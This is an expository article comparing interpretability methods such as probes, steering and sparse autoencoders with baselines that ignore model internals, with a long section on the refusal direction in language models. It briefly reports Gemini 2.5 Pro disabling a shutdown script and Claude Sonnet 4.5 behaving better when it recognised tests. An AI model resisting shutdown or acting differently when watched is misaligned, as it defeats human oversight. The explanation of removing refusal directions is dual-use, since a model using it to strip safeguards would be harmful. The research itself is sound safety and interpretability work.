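# Practical uses of interpretability findings, compared with baselines that ignore model internals

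## What an internal finding is, and what it is compared with

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing only records what they output. Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's *internals*, meaning its weights (the numbers set by training) and the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued the linguistic information they could recover from inside language networks, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

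Researchers have many findings about the internals of language models, the systems behind chatbots. One of the best known is the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's intermediate numbers that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Adding or removing this pattern changes whether the model refuses. It is much less clear what people can do with such findings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable, even though the workshop was about practical use. Even when a finding helps with a task, a simpler method that doesn't look inside the model may work just as well.

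### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list at each position using the earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is the list, or vector, at one layer and one position. In a large model it contains thousands of numbers, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them.

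Imagine a model so small that an activation holds only two numbers, so that each activation is a point on a sheet of paper. Take four requests, two that the model refuses and two that it answers, and record the activation at the last token of each, all at the same layer:

| What the model does | Activation | Extent along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Refuses | (1, 5) | 4.6 |
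| Answers | (4, −4) | −0.8 |
| Answers | (−4, 2) | −0.8 |

No cut-off on the first number separates the refused requests from the answered ones, because an answered request has a 4 there and a refused one has a 1. The second number fails in the same way. The refused requests average (3, 3) and the answered ones (0, −1), so the arrow from the answered average to the refused average is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). This is a *direction*, meaning a fixed vector in the space of activations. An activation (x₁, x₂) extends 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ along it. The last column of the table lists this value for each request, and the two groups are well separated there. Researchers treat the value as the strength of a property, in this case something to do with refusal. The property is spread across both numbers, which is why researchers usually look for directions and seldom for single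 units.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions rather than two, so some direction will almost always separate a few hundred examples into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. The direction therefore has to be tested on new examples, because a clean split of the examples used to find it is not evidence that it captures a real difference between the groups.

### Reading, changing and decomposing activations

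A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. In the toy model, the weights could be 0.6 and 0.8 and the threshold 1.7, halfway between the two groups, and the probe would predict a refusal whenever the sum was above 1.7. With real models, researchers collect labelled examples and fit the weights with a standard procedure, often logistic regression. Running the probe adds very little computation, since the model has to compute the activation anyway. A good score shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may never use it for the behaviour in question. Barez and colleagues also caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

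*Steering* changes activations while the model runs. Adding five units of the direction, which is (3, 4), to the answered request at (4, −4) gives (7, 0). This extends 4.2 along the direction, the average for refused requests. The remaining layers then use the altered activations. If the model now refuses a request that it used to answer, the direction influences refusal and is not just correlated with it. The direction can also be removed. The refused request at (5, 1) extends 3.8 along the direction, and subtracting 3.8 units gives (2.72, −2.04), which extends 0 along the direction and is unchanged perpendicular to it. The user has to tune how much to add, because too little has no effect and too much can ruin the text.

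Unlike probes and steering vectors, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not need a property chosen in advance. Researchers train this second network on many activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few *features* from a long list. Each feature has its own direction, and the training penalises both error in the rewritten activation and having features active at the same time. Suppose the toy model's list has three directions, (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The activation (3, 4) is then five units of the first direction only, while (4, 0) is four units of (1, 0). An activation's two numbers can represent three features as long as few of them are active together. A person or another model then tries to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

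*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between decomposing a network and searching it for a given concept. Researchers hope that SAE features will have readable meanings and that little will be left over as error, but they have had less success with the second. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, reports that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, but that the error shows no sign of disappearing.

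### The rivals, by the access they need

Several rival methods are *black-box*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. A user can prompt the model by telling it what to do or by putting a few worked examples before the request. A user can also sample several answers and keep the best. For detection, a separate model called a text classifier reads the request or the reply and labels it. *White-box* methods also read or change the model's internals.

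*Fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, is hard to classify because it changes a model's weights without requiring any understanding of them. Somebody must have access to the weights, either the user or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service, but the person who runs it only supplies examples, and an optimisation procedure does the rest. If the question is what findings about internals are worth, fine-tuning belongs with the *baselines that ignore internals*, next to prompting. Leaving it out would make every method that uses those findings look better than it should.

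Access also limits who can use internal findings. As Orgad and colleagues point out, most interpretability methods require weights and activations, which restricts them to models whose developers have released the weights. Someone who can reach a proprietary chatbot only through its text interface can't use a probe, however well it scores. The chatbot's developer can use any of these methods, and can also collect better training data, which outsiders often can't do. In the companion post to its essay, Google DeepMind's team calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline that its researchers must always compare against when they use internals to influence training.

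### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

Researchers who agree on all of the above still disagree on whether interpretability has proved useful, in large part because they define "interpretability" differently. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, reserves the word for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. He excludes a probe used only as a classifier, because nobody examines its direction or what else that direction might represent, and he counts such a probe among the baselines that interpretability has to beat. He also excludes monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, because that is text and not internal computation.

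SHIFT, a technique from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, is an example that does pass. The task is to build a classifier that predicts a person's profession without relying on gender, from data in which the two are correlated. SHIFT identifies units inside the model that seem related to gender and removes their influence before the final classifier is trained on top. The method can't run unless somebody judges what the units represent.

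DeepMind's team sorts methods by whether they use internals and whether their purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability* in the strict sense does both. A monitoring probe uses internals for another purpose, so the team classes it as "model internals", along with steering. Reading a chain of thought to explain an odd action counts as "black box interpretability". DeepMind and Marks are therefore closer on the strict meaning than they first appear, and neither would call a bare classifier understanding. They differ on scope. DeepMind's team used to work on methods that were both mechanistic and interpretability, but now includes methods that are either, and it counts monitoring probes among its programme's achievements. The team says that this broader work is no longer all mechanistic interpretability, and that whether it is remains the wrong question to ask.

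Some researchers take a wider view. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford says sceptics who place model improvement outside interpretability have "simply defined the field too narrowly". He grants that the choice of definition can affect funding and how people see the field, but thinks it does not change the intellectual project. Orgad and colleagues ask whether an insight about a model led people to take an action, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have taken. A method can pass that test because of its history alone. They count representation fine-tuning, a training method inspired by interpretability findings, among the successes, even though its users need not understand anything about the model they train.

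The same result can count for or against interpretability, depending on the definition. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a group at Google for adding probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. Few findings about internals have come closer to everyday use. This is a success for the field under DeepMind's scope, but under Marks's definition the probes are a baseline. The disagreement is greater when a probe beats a classifier built from SAE features, because one reader will count the result as a success for simple work with internals and another as a loss for interpretability to a method that doesn't involve any.

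Steering is harder to classify. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers there subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's team calls this internals without interpretability, since the purpose was control, and notes that the researchers' understanding of what was happening in the model was highly incomplete. The classification is less clear under Marks's definition, because someone had to interpret the vector as evaluation awareness, and it is arguable whether that amounts to understanding a computation.

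Some explanations of a model's behaviour use no internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes experiments in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working on a series of maths problems, disabled a script that was going to shut it down. DeepMind's researchers read the chain of thought, guessed that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else. After that, the model always complied. The team's broad definition of interpretability includes this work, but in a test of how much looking inside a model helps, it counts as a success for the baseline.

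Much of this confusion goes away if one asks separately whether access to internals helps and whether understanding them helps. Comparing a probe with a text classifier tests access. To test understanding, one can compare SAE features that a person has read and chosen with a probe given the same labelled data. The probe is the internal method in the first comparison and the baseline in the second, which is consistent as long as it is clear which question each comparison tests.

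### What a claim of usefulness has to specify

In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks requires that the task a finding is used for have a goal that makes no reference to interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit behind a behaviour (the set of components that produce it) does not, because only interpretability could achieve that goal, so there is no other method to compare it with.

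Marks asks for a "fair fight" between interpretability techniques and methods that use no interpretability. If a technique for honesty uses internals and some honesty-related data, he would compare it with instructing the model to be honest, prompting it with examples from the data, and fine-tuning it on the data. Showing only that the technique beats the unmodified model does not test it against any of these baselines.

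A method should be judged by its *marginal value*, which is what it adds on the task beyond the best rival, given the same data, effort and cost. A finding is *stable* if it recurs when researchers change the prompts, the random seeds, the settings or the model, but a stable finding can still have no use. Marks gives an invented example in which a rare numerical quirk in GPT-2, an early language model, makes the vector for the input "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be. The observation would be true, but he can't think of a use for it.

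## Which baselines a fair comparison needs

Almost any method looks useful when compared with a weak enough baseline. Weak baselines are still worth running because they take little effort and can rule out methods that add nothing, but deciding whether to use a method requires comparing it with strong baselines.

### Baselines with nothing to find

The lowest baseline is chance, which gives 50% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If 95% of the requests are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless reaches 95%, so the baseline should be a classifier that always gives the most common label.

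Shuffled labels are a stricter test. Researchers randomly reassign the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or threshold. Shuffling removes any real link between examples and labels, so a score well above chance suggests a fault in the procedure, such as testing on the training examples or picking the best of 30 layers by its test score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that this kind of check takes little computation. If the real labels score higher than each of 20 random shuffles, the p-value (the probability of coming first by luck) is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many regions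 without correcting for the number of tests.

For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the model and change how often it refuses. If the random vector has the same effect, then the direction of the steering vector doesn't matter. Random vectors are typically almost perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for random vectors in d dimensions its typical size is about 1/√d. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that is about 0.02.

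A random vector can be too easy a control to beat, since the model may make little use of most directions. A harder control draws random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations. If the intervention removes a direction, removing a random direction is also a weak control. Real activations usually extend very little along a random direction, so removing it barely changes the activations and will nearly always look harmless. The control should instead subtract a random vector as long as the one that the real intervention subtracts.

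Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to SAEs by training them on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. One version had fixed random feature directions and could learn only when to use them. Another could adjust each direction but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had fixed random weights for deciding which activations trigger each feature. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

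The controls were not completely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular part 0.6 times its length, which training can set freely, and in the other versions training could adjust whatever was not fixed. The experiment still shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses, but it doesn't show that SAE features are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations.

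A randomly initialised network tests whether a result depends on anything the model learned. Researchers keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it. Using only the description, it then judged whether marked words in a passage activated the feature.

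In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network gives the same word the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a describer can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

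The scores did not reflect one difference between the features. In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs capture something the network learned.

Probes need the same control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance, because a network with random weights still preserves some information about the words. The paper argues that tests of practical usefulness need these controls too, because a benchmark with no null model and no estimate of uncertainty can produce false discoveries.

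### Baselines that use the text and the model's answers

If the information is in the words, a method that reads only the words may be enough. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same splits, usually above 95%. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in phrasing helped a lot in separating them. The probes had learned phrasing too. When the researchers rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of them as harmful. On data like this, beating word counting by a few percentage points is weak evidence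 that a probe detects harm.

A stronger baseline is to give another language model the text and a well-written question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to test methods that translate activations into words. These methods insert activations from one model into a second model, which then answers questions about them. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, a method called LIT averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B and another called Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given the original text and the question, with no activations. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the text-only baseline 68%.

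Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks, so LIT could have succeeded by recovering the text. These tasks didn't require what Li and colleagues call *privileged* information, which is available from the internals but not from prompting. When they set up a task for which the two models contained different information, the answers often reflected the information in the second model rather than in the model under study.

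Asking the model questions can bring out more than the text contains, including things the model learned in training. For this baseline to be fair, whoever writes the prompt should be able to try several wordings, include worked examples, and *prefill* the reply, which means writing its first few words and letting the model continue. They should choose between these options using data separate from the test set.

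A single answer may not show rare behaviour, however good the question is. If a model does something in 2% of its answers, 100 independent samples have an 87% chance of including it at least once. Varying the prompts helps further when the behaviour depends on details of the request. A tool that beats a single sample may only save someone from taking more samples, which could be useful but is a weaker result.

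Fine-tuning is often the strongest baseline when labelled data is plentiful, but with only ten labels a good prompt may beat it. For detection, researchers can fine-tune a text classifier on the same examples a probe would use, and for control they can fine-tune the model itself. If fine-tuning works as well as the method based on the interpretability finding, the labels were enough and the finding added nothing. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, includes fine-tuning among its baselines for this reason.

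Complicated white-box methods also need to be compared with the simplest white-box method that could do the job, such as a linear probe or the difference between two average activations. If the simple method does as well as an SAE or a circuit analysis, the more complicated method isn't worth using for that task. If the complicated method does better, that still doesn't show that access to internals helps, since an SAE classifier could beat a probe while a text classifier beat both.

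### What has to be equal

Even with the right baselines, a comparison is unfair if one method gets better resources. If a probe is trained on 1,000 labelled examples and compared with a prompt written without any, the result mixes the value of the probe with the value of the labels. The person writing the prompt should get the same 1,000 examples, to use as worked examples or to choose between wordings. Labels used to select a layer or a steering strength should be counted too.

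The interpretability method and the baseline also need the same number of queries and attempts. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Patchscopes inserted an activation into each layer of the second model, producing one answer per layer, and the standard scoring rule counted Patchscopes as correct if any of those answers was correct. The plain question had one attempt. This mismatch favoured Patchscopes, which makes its low score more convincing, but if it had won, the extra attempts could have been the reason.

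Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Researchers tend to spend far more time on their own method than on the baseline. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated trials can mislead. An AI agent spent about 25 hours improving an interpretability tool and produced 78 versions. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, because the language models inside the tool gave different answers each time. Anyone who keeps the best of 78 scores on such a test will see progress even if there is none. The agent noticed the problem and switched to a test with 40 models.

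For the same reason, all methods should get the same amount of compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a large GPU to train each of their SAEs, though an SAE can be reused once trained. With that much compute, a baseline could draw many more samples or fine-tune a larger classifier. The comparison should also test all methods on the same examples, none of them used during development and some of them from a different source than the training data.

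The result also depends on who reads the output, because a person or an AI agent has to draw conclusions from a list of active features before it is useful. If an expert reads the features and a novice reads the model's answers, the result partly reflects the difference in their skill. The same reader should work with both, under the same instructions. A tool can still fail because the reader can't use its output, so it helps to measure separately whether the output contains the right information.

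### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool may appear useful only because nobody asked the model properly, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose an auditor uses a white-box tool to discover that a model that recommends cars rejects anything above a certain price, while an auditor without the tool, who sees only a list of decisions, misses the rule. If the model would have answered "because the price is too high" when asked for a reason, a question would have worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues argue that AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors, is open to this problem because it does not control what the models will explain or limit the number of black-box queries.

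They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the transcript of past inputs and decisions, V the explanation that the model gives when asked, and X a new input. The task is to predict Y, the model's yes-or-no answer to X. W is the output of the white-box tool. Write A(D, V) for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) for the highest accuracy with W added. Then

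0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information that W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. It is called conditional mutual information, written I(Y; W | D, V, X), and is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is 0, the tool can't improve the best possible accuracy.

The first inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. The second depends on how much learning W shifts the probability that the answer is yes. The best guess is whichever answer is more likely, so its accuracy exceeds 50% by the distance between this probability and one half. Learning W therefore can't raise accuracy by more than the average size of the shift, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(I/2).

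The formula gives an upper limit on the gain in accuracy and should not be read as an estimate, since the actual gain can be close to the limit or far below it. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely without the tool, and the tool's output moves the probability of yes to either 60% or 40%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 points. The output provides 0.0201 nats of information, which gives a limit of 10.03 points. Now suppose that yes already has a probability of 80% and the tool moves it to 70% or 90%. The output provides 0.032 nats, which gives a limit of 12.7 points, but the gain is zero because yes is the best guess with or without the tool.

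The bound applies to the best possible predictors. A real auditor may overlook information in the transcript, so a tool that points it out can raise the auditor's accuracy even when I is zero. A better auditor, or a better way of analysing the transcript, would make the tool redundant.

### The Pando experiment

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to control for this confounder. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by its own hidden rule. The models decide whether to buy a car, watch a film, or flag a request as violating a policy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price, and each rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A third of the models learned to give a faithful explanation after each decision. Another third learned to give a misleading one, based on a different tree that shared no fields with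 the real rule. The rest learned only the decisions.

An auditing agent then sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs from the same set. Every version of the agent works from the same ten queries with the same instructions, and at most one extra source of information:

- For the elicited explanation, the researchers prefill the model's decision and the word "because", and record the next ten tokens.
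- Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each input word's vector would change the model's preference for yes over no. RelP, short for relevance patching, is a refined version of the same calculation.
- The SAE method lists the features with the most influence on the decision, along with descriptions of them.
- The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into predicted words, as if that layer were the last.
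- Circuit tracing maps the chains of features that lead from the input to the answer.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that uses neither a language model nor internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten decisions, and lets the rest vote. The table gives percentage accuracy on the other inputs, averaged over 240 models in each condition, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly ±2 points.

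| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

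The faithful condition shows the confounder's effect. There, the agent using RelP scored 6.4 points higher than the agent with no extra information, but 2.4 points lower than the agent that asked the model for its reasons. When the models had learned no explanations, RelP beat asking by 3.3 points, and when the explanations were misleading, asking was worse than not asking. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the agent with no tool by more than half a point, and circuit tracing did worse than that agent in two of the three conditions. The main results use the best version from each family of methods, including several kinds of SAE analysis, so a lack of effort on the tools is unlikely to explain their poor results.

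The voting trees make the gains from gradients look less impressive. They beat plain gradients in two conditions and come within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations are misleading. They have an advantage, since the program is given the fact that the rule is a decision tree. Still, their score shows that the ten decisions contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so RelP may help partly by compensating for the agent's mistakes. More queries can also substitute for RelP. With three decisions instead of ten, the agent with RelP led the agent with no tool by about 10 points in the no-explanation and misleading conditions, and the gap shrank as the number of decisions grew.

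RelP does better at identifying which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the agent named. Without explanations, RelP reached 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the agent with no tool and 68.0% for the voting trees. Much of this advantage does not show up in the accuracy figures because the agent must also work out thresholds, such as the price at which the decision changes.

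To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers calculated the importance score each tool gave each field with two possible values in 80 car-buying models, then measured what explained the variation in these scores. For RelP, whether the field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation, after allowing for which field it was and what value it had. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and 2% or less for the SAE methods. It was also 2% for the logit lens, where the identity of the field accounted for 47%, so the logit lens gave some fields high scores whether or not the model used them. Given a BMW, an SAE may well show features for BMW cars, but the auditor already knows the car's brand and needs to find out whether it affects the decision.

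These results come from Gemma-2-2B, which has only two billion parameters. The rules are artificial, and each relevant fact appears as a labelled field in the input, which suits methods that score individual words. Most of the agents got an explanation or a tool's output but not both, so the table doesn't show what RelP would add for an auditor who had already asked the model. The agents also couldn't choose their queries. An obvious black-box method for an auditor who can is to change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues used this method to establish which fields mattered, with 10,000 new values per field. They list queries chosen by the agent as a next step. Until someone runs that comparison, the advantage of gradients has been shown only for auditors with a few random examples.

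The negative results also depend on the condition of the models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the car-buying models that had learned no explanations. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and a language model could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers restored much of what had been lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. This correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat a black-box agent on less damaged models, but it makes Pando's conclusion about the logit lens less certain. The damage may have weakened the black-box results too. In one example they give, a released model offered no reason when asked to explain its decision.

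## The refusal direction: how it is found and how far it holds

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly released chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's internal activations, they found one direction that controls whether the model refuses. Several groups have since repeated the result and tested its limits, so it is a good case for asking what it means for a finding to be stable.

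### Computing the direction

The method starts with two sets of prompts, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on every prompt and record the activation at one layer and one position, usually a token at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to start its reply. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

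The prompt sets can be small. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind, as does the public code for the original method. They chose the layer and position by comparing candidates on separate prompts.

Suppose an activation holds three numbers. Two harmful requests have the activations (4, 0, 3) and (2, 4, 3), which average (3, 2, 3). Two harmless requests have (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which average (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (2, 1, 2). Adding it to the harmless request at (2, 0, 1) gives (4, 1, 3), which is further along this direction than either harmful request.

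Adding a refusal direction can be enough to change a real model's reply. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added one to Llama 3 8B at the most effective layer, the model refused 100% of the harmless instructions. Suppressing the direction lowers the refusal rate.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. Besides being harmful, harmful requests have their own topics and wording, and the model refuses most of them. The resulting direction combines these differences, and much of the later work tries to separate them.

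### New prompts, languages, models and training

A direction is stable in its geometry if recomputing it gives nearly the same vector, and stable in its effect if the new vector changes behaviour in the same way. The evidence for a stable effect is much stronger.

Three groups induced refusal by adding vectors derived from different collections of harmful prompts, so the effect doesn't depend on one collection. Zhao and colleagues used AdvBench and two others, Joad and colleagues used WildGuardMix among others, and Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used SALAD-Bench in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

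The vector itself is noisier, because 32 prompts are a small sample. Suppose activations within each set typically lie a distance s from their average, and the true averages lie D apart. Two directions computed from independent samples of n prompts per set then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 2s²/(nD²)). With n = 32, this is 0.94 if s equals D, but 0.80 if s is twice D. The cosine between the directions for two kinds of refusal should therefore be compared with the cosine between directions computed from two samples of the same kind.

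These experiments provide little evidence about whether the same refusal direction works in other languages. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated the result in English, and the later experiments described here also rely on English prompts. A direct test would compute the direction from translations of the same prompts, compare it with the English direction, and check whether the English direction changes refusal in another language, such as Korean.

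The method carries over between models, but the direction itself does not. A direction from Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers and one from Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so one model's direction can't be added to the other's activations. The amount to add also varies by model. Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest amount that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts without refusing too many harmless ones, and settled on 100 units for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. All the models in these studies have openly released weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest current systems would be an extrapolation.

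Further training can change a model's behaviour without changing these representations much. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples, the models accepted harmful requests they would previously have refused. The signal for harmfulness in the activations hardly changed, and the researchers report similar results for the representation of refusal. A direction may therefore persist after it has stopped predicting what the model does. This fine-tuning was narrow, and more extensive training could change the representations more.

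### Harmfulness as a separate property

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide in the data used to find the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues separated them by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at two token positions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's words, the activations for these exceptions mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's markers, they mostly resembled those for other requests that got the same response, an answer or a refusal.

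The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is weak evidence by itself that they are distinct, since activations at different positions can differ for many reasons. The researchers also ran a more convincing behavioural test. They took harmless requests, asked the model whether each could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognised harm would therefore answer "Certainly", whereas a model that was refusing might answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

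The refusal direction therefore seems closer to a tendency to decline than to a judgement that the request is harmful. This can make findings less stable, because two researchers who read activations a few tokens apart may measure different properties and give them the same name. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions varied more.

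### Several directions with the same effect

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but there could still be others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it controlled refusal with little effect on other answers.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for *cones* of such directions. A cone with two basis vectors b₁ and b₂ contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ where λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative and not both zero. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five perpendicular basis vectors whose directions influenced refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and larger Qwen 2.5 models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

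The toy model shows how one direction can be enough even though many would work. Suppose it refuses whenever the total of the activation's first and third numbers is more than 4. The harmful requests have totals of 7 and 5, and the harmless ones have totals of 1 and 3. Adding (2, 1, 2) to the harmless request at (2, 0, 1) raises its total from 3 to 7. Adding (2, −2, 1) instead, which is equally long but has a cosine of only 0.44 with the first vector, raises the total to 6. Either vector makes the model refuse, because refusal in the later layers depends only on this total. The first vector changes the second number to 1 and the other changes it to −2, and the model might use that number for something else, such as the wording of the reply.

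In real models, perpendicular directions can interact because each layer transforms what it receives. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one direction changed how strongly later activations expressed a perpendicular one. They therefore call two directions *representationally independent* only if intervening on either leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. By training directions to meet this condition, they found several that still influenced refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect weakened as they searched for more. The search may have missed mechanisms behind other kinds of refusal, because it used the same target replies for every direction and the researchers had produced those replies using the ordinary refusal direction.

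### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline requests that are ambiguous, that need abilities they lack, or that concern things they know nothing about. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets involved safety or policy, two missing abilities, and two missing information, while one consisted of harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and policy tended to be more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information.

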